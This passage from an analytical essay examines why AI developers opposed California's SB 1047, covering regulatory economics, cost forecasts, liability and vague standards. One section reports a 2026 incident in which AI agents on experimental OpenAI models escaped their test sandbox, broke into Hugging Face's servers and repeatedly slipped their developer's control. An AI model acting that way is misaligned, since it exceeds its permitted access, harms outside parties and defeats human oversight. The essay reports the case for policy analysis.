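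Stigler's general claim was too strong. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of his article lists the article's most famous sentence, about industries acquiring regulation, as the first of five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defended a more moderate version. He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford the trials that the US Food and Drug Administration requires more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed because of the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. On this view, an incumbent's support for or opposition to a safety rule does not prove whether the rule is useful.

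Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explained how a company can profit from a cost it also bears. A company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor loses money immediately and may never recover it, whereas raising the competitor's costs can be profitable right away. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* summarises the 1983 model, in which a dominant firm faces a fringe of smaller competitors. Higher costs lead the fringe to produce less and charge more, so the dominant firm gains customers or can charge a higher price. The strategy works if that gain exceeds the increase in the dominant firm's own costs, even if the rivals stay in the market.

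This mechanism depends on costs that rise with every unit sold. Most of the direct costs in frontier AI bills are fixed. An audit, for example, costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. A fixed cost gives rivals no reason to raise their prices, so it helps a company mainly by driving rivals out or discouraging new ones. The bills exempted small developers, which removed much of that potential benefit. A large developer could still benefit if a rule was harder for another large developer to follow.

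### Why one industry takes both sides

Climate policy is a useful comparison because companies in the same industry have openly fought each other over it. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) studies the cap-and-trade bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The aluminium producer Alcoa campaigned for the bill, while its competitor Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Both used a lot of electricity, but Alcoa had secured hydroelectric power for nearly 70 percent of its smelting, while Noranda's only smelter bought its power from a utility that burned coal.

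Kennard's model has two firms that make the same product and a policymaker who cares about both policy and campaign contributions. A rule raises each firm's cost per unit, but by different amounts. If *a* is the price at which customers would buy nothing, and *c* is the cost per unit that the rule adds for each firm, then firm A earns:

profit of A = (*a* − 2*c*_A + *c*_B)² / 9

A's profit rises only if the rule costs B more than twice as much per unit as it costs A. With *a* at $100, each firm earns $1,111 without the rule. A rule that adds $1 to A's unit cost and $4 to B's raises A's profit to $1,156 and cuts B's to $961. If the rule added $1 to A's unit cost and only $1.50 to B's, A's profit would fall to $1,100, and both firms would oppose the rule even though it raised A's costs less than B's.

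Firms are less likely to support a rule that exempts their foreign competitors. In an industry of four domestic firms, Kennard's formula implies that a firm gains only if its cost of adjusting is less than three quarters of its rivals'. If two of the four were instead foreign and exempt, the firm's cost would have to be less than a quarter of its one domestic rival's. A rule that covered every seller in the market, foreign or domestic, would not have this effect.

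Kennard then tested the idea on American public companies, starting with 8,216 firms in 276 industries. Firms were more likely to lobby for the bill if more of their competitors were in areas that relied on coal. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a relative increase of about 70 percent in the probability of supportive lobbying, which was low to begin with. The firm's own location made little difference. These are correlations, and missing data cut the two main samples to 2,722 and 531 firms, but they suggest that companies may care more about which other firms a rule burdens than about how large the burden is.

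Kennard also shows that making compliance cheaper does not always strengthen regulation. If the firm with high costs finds a cheaper way to comply, it has less reason to oppose a strict rule. But the leading firm also loses some of its advantage, so it has less reason to campaign for the rule. In some cases the second effect is larger, and the policymaker chooses a weaker rule.

Companies lobby on both sides, so their total spending is a poor measure of opposition. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) counted more than a billion dollars of corporate lobbying on climate issues between 2006 and 2009. It proposed that the companies with the lowest and highest emissions spend more than those in between.

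### Opposition from companies that would gain

Alcoa and Noranda could tell in advance whether the bill would help or hurt them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) examines cases where people can't tell. Its example concerns voters, but it also works for companies. Suppose a reform would affect 100 companies. Forty know that they will gain $20 million each. Of the other sixty, twenty will also gain $20 million each and forty will lose $20 million each, but none of the sixty knows which group it is in. Each of them therefore faces an average loss of $6.7 million and opposes the reform. A majority is then against a reform that would benefit sixty companies and raise the combined profits of all 100 by $400 million. This can happen even if every company is rational and unafraid of risk.

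Fernandez and Rodrik used this to explain a pattern in trade policy. Businesses in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s resisted the opening of their economies but became its strongest defenders afterwards. The two economists also argued that uncertainty favours the status quo over time. Voters learn who gains and who loses only if a reform goes ahead. They can then reverse it if it proves unpopular, but they keep rejecting a reform that hasn't been tried because they remain uncertain about its effects.

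That second argument does not always hold. In a 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, the economist Antonio Ciccone showed that uncertainty can increase support for reform even in Fernandez and Rodrik's model. Workers who can stay in their old jobs if moving looks too expensive have limited losses, so they may favor a reform whose outcome is uncertain. Those who do move have already paid the cost by the next vote and then want to keep the reform. Uncertainty can therefore turn companies against a rule that would suit them, but it does not always do so.

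Kennard recounts that local utilities, including the electricity company Xcel, opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard was much harder on its competitors' older gas plants, and joined a campaign for a stricter one in 2007. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) describes how such shifts can develop over several rounds of policymaking, and criticises earlier research for assuming that a company's position stays fixed. A company that fights a bill and later lives comfortably with a similar law may have exaggerated its objections, but it may also have learned more about how the rules affect it.

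### How cost forecasts compare with actual costs

Companies usually describe the burden of a bill before anyone has had to comply. Environmental and workplace safety rules offer some evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) found 25 rules, mostly American, that had both a cost forecast from the regulator and a detailed later study of the outcome. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual figure fell within its stated error range or within 25 percent of its central estimate, and they judged three things separately.

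| What the regulator forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total direct cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

(The abstract of this 1999 draft lists six forecasts of total cost as too low, but six is the figure for unit costs.) The published version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), expanded the sample to 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for three.

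New technology explains part of the difference. Regulators usually base a forecast on existing equipment, and companies then find something cheaper. But some rules cost less because they achieved less. For four of the twelve overestimates in the draft, compliance differed substantially from what the regulator had expected. The two main federal agencies in the sample overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. The sample also contains unusually many market-based rules, such as tradable permits, whose costs regulators overestimated in seven cases out of eight.

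Harrington and colleagues left out industry forecasts because they expected companies to have strategic reasons to exaggerate. Their counts therefore do not measure how much companies exaggerate. They mention a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which used rough data for whole sectors and found that industry overestimated the capital cost of pollution control somewhat more than the regulator did. In the best-known case, early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits later traded at about $150.

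A company can also overestimate the cost of compliance without intending to mislead. It has little reason to design the cheapest way of complying with a bill that may change or fail, so its analysts may use the price of existing equipment. Opposition can add to the error by delaying the rule, which gives engineers time to find cheaper methods. The original figure might have been more accurate if the rule had taken effect immediately.

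This evidence justifies some scepticism about an industry's forecast of direct costs, but it does not provide a fixed factor for scaling that forecast down. The later evidence is also thin. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 major environmental rules and found that most dealt with how companies complied, while only some provided information about unit costs.

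The comparison is even less informative about the other terms in the identity. Regulators rarely count disrupted production, managers' lost time or abandoned investments. Harrington and colleagues cite one study of the steel industry in which each dollar of reported pollution spending was associated with as much as $12 in total costs, and another of eleven industries in which it was associated with only 80 cents, because companies saved money elsewhere. A developer that predicts large indirect costs could be right even if it overestimates the cost of testing.

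### Precedent cost

A company can also object to a cheap rule because it might make a stricter one more likely. In the simplest case, this precedent cost is the increase in the probability of the stricter rule multiplied by the cost of that rule. If a $1.5 million reporting rule raises the chance of a later $1 billion rule by two percentage points, its precedent cost is $20 million, more than thirteen times its direct cost.

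One law can make another more likely. It may create an office whose staff collect evidence and propose amendments. Other states can copy its definitions. Companies that have built a compliance team will find it harder to argue that compliance is impossible, and legislators may ask for more once they see that the first requirements were manageable.

Some environmental programmes did grow in this way. Critics of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste, complain that Congress designed it for Love Canal and a few other large sites, but it then became enormous. A treaty and new legislation later required larger cuts in CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, than the first forecast of phase-out costs had covered. Harrington and colleagues chose not to study whether programmes generally outgrow their original purpose, partly because the question is hard to state in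 a form that can be tested with data.

The precedent a law sets can also benefit a company. A company that expects some law to pass may support a mild one in the hope that it will satisfy legislators and prevent a stricter one. One company could therefore support a reporting duty that another opposes, because they expect different outcomes without it.

Fear of precedent is an easy explanation to abuse because it fits almost any opposition to a mild bill. A company's counterproposals are better evidence of its motive. If it mainly fears later rules, it should care a lot about clauses that limit them, such as federal preemption or a ban on local rules, and relatively little about the length of a required report.

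### Five tests for telling motives apart

A company can sincerely object to one part of a bill and still oppose the bill after that part is removed. Suppose a campaign would cost $2 million and cut the bill's chances by ten percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the bill would cost the company more than $20 million. A company that expects to lose $30 million from liability and $50 million from the precedent can honestly say that liability is reason enough to oppose the bill. But if legislators remove the liability clause, the remaining $50 million still justifies the campaign. If the two costs were $15 million each, removing either would end the opposition.

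Companies also choose which reasons to publish. A legislator is more likely to respond to a warning about startups or national security than to one about a large company's profits. The engineers who write a technical objection may believe it, even if the executives who approve the campaign have other motives. Five tests help identify which reasons matter most to a company, though each can mislead.

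1. How large is the cost? If a requirement costs much less than the campaign against it, the direct cost cannot explain the campaign. This works best for tests, audits and reports, which someone can price, and worst for liability and precedent.

2. Does opposition fall when a clause goes? A company that objects mainly to one provision should soften once legislators remove it. If it does not, something else was enough to sustain its opposition. But a company may also hold out because it expects further concessions, or because the amendment solved only part of the problem.

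3. Is the company consistent across jurisdictions? An objection to a requirement as such should apply wherever a government proposes it. A company that accepts an audit in one place and fights the same audit in another may care more about who enforces it, or about the precedent. The comparison is only fair if the legal texts are similar, and a later change of position may reflect experience, as it did for Xcel.

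4. Do parties that the bill would not regulate oppose it too? They would have no compliance costs of their own, so their opposition must come from somewhere else, such as an investment in a regulated company, dependence on its products, fear of later rules, a general dislike of regulation or a misreading of the bill. Their motives are not necessarily those of the developers they side with.

5. Does the company already do what the bill requires? If it does, the direct cost of the requirement is close to zero, and the objection must concern the change from a voluntary practice to a legal duty. A company can revise or abandon its own policy whenever it likes, but under a law it may need permission, and a court may judge how well it kept its word. The practice and the duty have to match in detail, though, because a company that tests its models in its own way may still face real costs if the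 law prescribes another.

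## Liability for catastrophic harm

A developer's largest potential loss under SB 1047 was compensation for a catastrophe, because the bill capped civil penalties but not damages. Opponents called this a new kind of liability, while supporters replied that negligence law already imposed most of it.

### How a developer would have become liable

Suppose a developer releases a covered model, and a criminal group uses it to shut down a power grid, causing $2 billion in damage. Under the text the California Legislature passed, the state's case against the developer would have had four steps.

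1. The developer had a duty to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm. The word "enabling" extended this duty to crimes that other people committed with the model.
2. The attack had to count as a critical harm. It would, because it hit critical infrastructure and did more than $500 million in damage, but only if the model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it.
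3. The attorney general had to show that the developer broke its duty and that this caused the damage. The developer's safety protocol would have been part of the evidence. A developer that took reasonable care and was unlucky would not have owed damages for the attack.
4. The court could then order remedies. If the computing power used to train the model cost $500 million, the maximum penalty was $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The attorney general could also recover damages, legal fees and punitive damages, which California law reserves for malice, fraud or oppression.

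Two clauses made this liability hard to avoid. A developer could not pass it on to customers by contract, and a court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to escape it.

Any death, injury, property damage or theft was enough to trigger a penalty, even if it was not a critical harm. A developer whose poor security let thieves steal a model could therefore have owed a penalty even if nobody used the model to hurt anyone.

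The bill gave injured people no new claim of their own, but it preserved whatever claims they had under other laws.

### What negligence law already allowed

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites an existing law, section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Victims of the grid attack could have sued the developer under this law without SB 1047, but they would have had to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to strangers and that the criminals' decision to attack did not break the chain of causation. Courts usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable, but they had not settled this for frontier models when legislators debated the bill.

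In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most software use, and courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. This limit is real but narrow, because third parties have no contract with the developer and the rule on financial losses does not block claims for death, injury or damaged property. The rule would matter more to businesses that lost only income in the blackout. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak recover that kind of loss.

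| Issue | Negligence law alone | What SB 1047 added |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by someone else | A court decides whether the developer owed a duty | A statutory duty to guard against critical harms that the model materially enables |
| Who can sue | Injured people | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Damages, and punitive damages in the worst cases | The same, plus penalties of 10% or 30% of compute cost |
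| Evidence of poor care | Whatever the plaintiff can obtain | A written protocol, test records and yearly audits |
| Contracts that shift the loss | Often valid between businesses | Void for liability under the bill |

### Two readings of the bill

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) supports the sponsors' reading that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law and that the bill mostly clarified what this meant for frontier models. In its July letter on the bill, Anthropic (2024) explained why the clarification might matter. Courts rightly do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against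 it, and described the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law".

Opponents thought the bill made developers liable for other people's crimes, and Meta made the same complaint about open releases. Andreessen Horowitz devoted a section of its letter to "new civil liability", but most of that section is about the number of duties, the lack of agreed safety benchmarks and the attorney general's powers. Those powers included seeking a court order to shut down or delete a model, though the bill's final text no longer named these remedies. Little of the letter is about compensation after a catastrophe.

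Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already bans bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker but do not make a careless developer compensate anyone, the gap the sponsors wanted to close.

The bill's text supports the sponsors on the standard of care, which was ordinary negligence, and the opponents on remedies, which went well beyond negligence. Brookings understated the remedies when it wrote that the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The state could seek an injunction without meeting that condition.

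### What a developer could expect to pay

A law that only clarifies a duty can still cost a developer money if it makes courts more likely to enforce that duty. A developer's expected liability for one year is:

chance of a catastrophe × chance that a court holds the developer liable × damages

The table uses an assumed 50% chance that a court would hold the developer liable. The middle column corresponds to about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, close to the value American agencies put on a life in cost-benefit analysis.

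| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | $500 million in damages | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $25,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $250,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 100 | $2.5 million | $50 million | $500 million |

The direct compliance cost estimated earlier was about $1.5 million for one large model. For a developer that releases one such model a year, expected liability exceeds that cost if the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe is above about 1 in 3,300. For a $500 million catastrophe, the threshold is 1 in 167.

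But some of this liability would exist without the bill. If victims had a 30 percent chance of winning under negligence law alone, and SB 1047 raised that to 50 percent, the bill would account for only two fifths of each figure. For a $10 billion catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, that is $2 million of the $5 million in expected annual liability. A $50 million civil penalty with the same chances would add only $25,000.

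The inputs are guesses, since no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. Two companies could reasonably disagree by a factor of a thousand about the probability, and so about the cost. A company that thinks such catastrophes are far-fetched should expect to pay almost nothing for them. Anthropic saw this as an advantage of its approach, because companies that honestly doubted the risks could choose not to guard against them, "at their own peril". A sceptical company might still worry about being wrongly found liable, or about the legal fees for a case it would win.

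### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell argued that a party that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

Two hypothetical developers each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage and a 50 percent chance of being held liable if it happens. One has $100 billion in assets and the other has $20 billion. A safety measure that costs $10 million a year would halve either developer's chance of causing the damage.

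| | $100 billion in assets | $20 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability without the measure | $50 million | $10 million |
| Expected liability with the measure | $25 million | $5 million |
| Saving to the developer | $25 million | $5 million |
| Reduction in expected damage | $50 million | $50 million |

The richer developer would buy the measure for fear of liability. The poorer one would have to spend $10 million to save only $5 million, although the public would benefit just as much. Its owners and managers would have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including the loss of the business, but liability alone gives them too little incentive, and this shortfall grows with the size of the possible disaster.

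A catastrophe could cause more damage than the company responsible could pay for, which weakens the case for relying on lawsuits to prevent the worst harms. This also limits how much of the opposition liability can explain, since a company has no financial reason to fear the part of a judgment that it could never pay. Governments often deal with the problem by requiring insurance, as they do for cars and nuclear plants, but SB 1047 did not. Its clause on affiliates would only have stopped a rich company from using a poor subsidiary to avoid liability.

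### Fines, liability rules and shields elsewhere

The laws and bills that developers have faced since 2024 differ widely in how they treat penalties and compensation. The table applies four of them to a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue that spent $1 billion on computing power to train its model.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Compensation for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion (3% of turnover) | Left to other laws |
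| SB 1047 | $100 million, then $300 million | No cap on damages in a suit by the attorney general |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Left to other laws |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No enforcement measure for its safety plan | None, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |

The European fine is by far the largest penalty, and the Commission can impose it before any harm occurs. The penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 would have been as large only if the model's computing power had cost $15 billion. But a company knows the maximum European fine in advance and can survive it. SB 53 has neither large penalties nor damages. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that liability provisions in the bill were traded away after industry lobbying.

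The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have made national negligence claims easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The EU did revise its separate Product Liability Directive, which covers software and doesn't require proof of negligence. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim under them.

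Some developers have since sought protection from liability. Illinois's SB 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would shield a frontier developer from liability for harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had published a safety plan and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes OpenAI's support as a shift from resisting restrictive bills to promoting a permissive one.

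Negligence is much easier to prove than recklessness. If the shield cut the chance of a successful claim from 50 to 5 percent, a developer's expected liability would fall by 90 percent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators write stricter liability bills, told Munis that the exchange was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. OpenAI said the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass, and in July Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

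### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI without relying on any law like SB 1047. The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

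SB 53 was little help to the state. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, and that Wiener argued Newsom should have chosen the original bill. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

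Bonta relied on two older and much broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising safeguards and then breaking its internal policies. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

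Bonta is asking the court to end the alleged practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and order restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If the court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, they could reach $5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under the same law and a related one on false advertising.

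OpenAI replied that California's suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Boone noted that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and its suit names chief executive Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

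These cases show that the veto of SB 1047 left developers with considerable legal exposure. A state can ask a court to order a company to change how it tests its models even when nobody has died. But the claims could fail, and general laws fit frontier AI less precisely than a statute written for it would. The California suit does not seek damages for victims, who would have to bring their own claims.

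SB 1047 would also have been an imperfect fit for the Hugging Face attack. No one has reported damage close to $500 million, and the bill's ban on using an unreasonably risky model exempted training and reasonable evaluation. But its other precautions applied from before training began, and it would have required an incident report if a covered model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

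### How much of the opposition liability explains

Anthropic's position is the best evidence that at least one developer could accept liability. In its July letter, Anthropic asked the legislature to hold companies responsible for "actual catastrophes" instead of prescribing precautions. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice and materially contributed to a disaster, even if someone else had helped to cause it. This was close to what opponents called unacceptable. After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that considering a company's protocol when assessing its liability would create "real incentives" to take foreseeable risks seriously.

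Anthropic may have had commercial reasons for this preference. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals expects to pay less than them under a negligence rule. Anthropic also had far fewer assets than Google or Meta in 2024, so it had less to lose in a judgment. But OpenAI was also much smaller than Google, and it opposed the bill.

OpenAI's later support for the Illinois liability shield suggests that liability matters to it, because a company that expected to pay almost nothing for catastrophes would gain little from the shield. This is weaker evidence that liability mattered to OpenAI in 2024, when it publicly opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should make the rules.

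The added liability could have justified a campaign only under fairly pessimistic assumptions. In the earlier example, a $2 million campaign was worthwhile only against a bill that would cost the company more than $20 million. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, SB 1047 would take ten years to add $20 million in expected liability. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, it would take a thousand years. Liability is therefore a plausible main motive for a rich company that privately takes catastrophic risk seriously, but a poor explanation for companies that thought the danger remote, unless they mainly feared mistaken verdicts. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz would not have been defendants, though they could have lost money through the companies they owned.

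### Whether safer models would lower the exposure

Safer models should reduce a developer's expected liability by making a catastrophe less likely and by making it easier for the developer to show that it took reasonable care. Suppose better safety methods cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the chance of being held liable for it from 50 to 30 percent. Expected liability would fall from $5 million to $1.5 million a year.

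A developer deciding whether to oppose a bill could not easily count on better safety methods to reduce its liability costs. Tests can show that a model refuses dangerous requests in a laboratory, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of disaster from a 1 in 10,000 risk. More capable models could also cause larger disasters, which would offset some of the reduction in risk. Because SB 1047 compared each developer's safety protocol with those of its peers, better methods across the industry would have raised the standard for every developer. A company that adopted them late could have faced more liability than before.

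Safety research can also help a plaintiff. A developer that studies a danger and publishes warnings about it will struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. In the California case, Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence against the company.

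## Vague standards and regulators' discretion

Many critics of SB 1047 worried that California could decide a developer's precautions were inadequate and sue before anyone came to harm. They argued that a company could not know in advance what would count as adequate. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and was not covered by the bill, also listed a lack of clarity among its concerns, and Fortune (2024) reported that opponents in general found the language too vague.

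### The disputed words

| Wording | When it applied | What a developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Covered guidance" | Early drafts | Incorporate all applicable guidance, including guidance that nobody had written yet |
| "Reasonable assurance" | By June 2024 | Have a protocol that gave this degree of confidence that its models would pose no unreasonable risk |
| "Under penalty of perjury" | Until August 2024 | Have a senior officer swear that the company complied |
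| "Reasonable care" | As passed | Take the precautions a sensible developer would take |
| "Unreasonable risk" | Every version | Hold back any model whose risk of critical harm was unreasonable |

The bill's covered guidance included standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from California's Frontier Model Division, which did not exist yet. It also included the practices of comparable developers and anything that experts in universities or non-profits commonly recognised. A coalition of trade associations called this unworkable, arguing that nobody could tell what would qualify. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) partly agreed, finding the language "arguably overly vague" and noting that many of the bill's definitions depended on reasonableness.

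By June, the bill only required developers to "consider" guidance from NIST, the division and other reputable bodies. Andreessen Horowitz replied that courts and regulators often use optional guidelines to judge what is reasonable, so a company could still be sued for departing from them. Courts do often use guidelines this way in negligence cases.

Andreessen Horowitz also objected that the bill's definition of "reasonable assurance" stated only that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Accountants use "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence, and detailed auditing standards explain the term, but frontier developers had no similar standards.

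In an interview with Wiener that July, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked who would decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The August amendments made this no easier to answer. Developers now had to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk, so someone had to judge both how much danger was tolerable and how much effort a developer owed. The opponents' *Floor Alert* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024) asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out misuse. It could be under the bill, because the ban covered only unreasonable risks, but the text did not say how much risk could remain.

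The perjury clause caused the most alarm. The sworn certificate had to describe how much harm the model might cause and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent it. Andreessen Horowitz feared that an officer who left out some remote disaster could face prosecution. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that perjury requires an intentional lie. He was right, since California's perjury law covers statements people know are false, not honest misjudgements. Andreessen Horowitz was more convincing when it predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative even if no officer ever went to prison.

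Some of the other complaints were weak. Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill's definition of AI could cover ordinary software because it left words such as "outputs" and "environments" undefined. But the developer's duties applied only to models above the compute and cost thresholds and to their derivatives. The Chamber of Commerce complained that critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, but to count, a campaign would have had to cause mass casualties, $500 million in damage or comparably grave harm.

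### How a vague duty becomes expensive

A vague legal duty can be inexpensive to comply with if courts have already clarified it. Drivers owe other people reasonable care, but few hire a lawyer to find out what that means, because courts have decided thousands of cases about driving. Frontier developers had no such cases to consult. The version of SB 1047 that companies were fighting in July 2024 also increased the financial risk of this uncertainty, because it would have let the Frontier Model Division issue more specific requirements later and the attorney general seek penalties before any harm occurred.

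A dispute could have developed like this:

1. In January, a developer writes its protocol and begins a training run that lasts six months.
2. In April, the division publishes guidance that recommends a test the protocol does not include.
3. In July, the developer considers the guidance, decides that its own tests are good enough, and releases the model.
4. In September, the attorney general sues and cites the guidance as evidence that the protocol never gave reasonable assurance.

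Suppose the developer's tests cost $2 million and the division's would cost $12 million, so the developer saves $10 million by keeping its own. Suppose also that the model's computing power cost $500 million, which makes the maximum penalty for a first violation $50 million. If the developer thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance of paying the full penalty, it should buy the more expensive tests, even though the state might have accepted the cheaper ones.

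If the state could sue only after a catastrophe, and the chance of one were 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000. The developer would have no financial reason to spend $10 million to avoid it. This is why pre-harm enforcement mattered so much to both sides. The extra $10 million is a cost of uncertainty for the company, but it also gives the public a precaution that the company would not otherwise have taken, which is worth having if the additional tests find real dangers.

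The bill did limit the division's power to change which models were covered, although Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it put no guardrails on that power. The bill text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis required any new compute threshold to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. A five-member board, with one seat for industry and one for the open-source community, would have supervised the division. The bill gave much less direction on what the division's safety guidance should contain.

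### Anthropic's case against pre-harm enforcement

Anthropic, which already did much of what the bill required, made the most detailed argument against these powers. In its letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) reported that it had applied its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches. It found the policy effective and "a reasonable burden" for any company with the resources to train a covered model. Anthropic also wanted the law to require such plans, because it did not believe private companies had enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks.

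Anthropic objected to letting the state decide what the plans should contain. It argued that enforcement before any harm occurs might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that in AI safety those practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". Its example was its own policy, which senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months writing. The policy was less than a year old and the first of its kind in the industry, and the first product launch under it revealed many ambiguities. If Anthropic could not foresee how its own policy would work, a state agency was likely to do worse. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that officials would "simply be wrong" about which measures prevent catastrophes, and would impose requirements that were burdensome, useless or both.

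Anthropic also objected that the Frontier Model Division would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models. It thought the division might base its decisions on its opinions or "political agenda", and that this could harm startups and independent developers as well as large companies.

Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety plan but letting them choose its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The proposal would also abolish the division and let another agency raise the thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic also asked legislators to delete the catch-all category of other grave harms, which it called vague.

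Even with these changes, the liability that Anthropic proposed for catastrophes would have relied on the vague terms "reasonable care" and "best practices", and a court would have decided what they meant only after a disaster. This would have favored developers, most of whom would never have had a court judge their precautions, but nobody could have forced a company to fix a bad plan before it failed. Companies can be wrong about which precautions work, and outsiders suffer much of the harm when they are.

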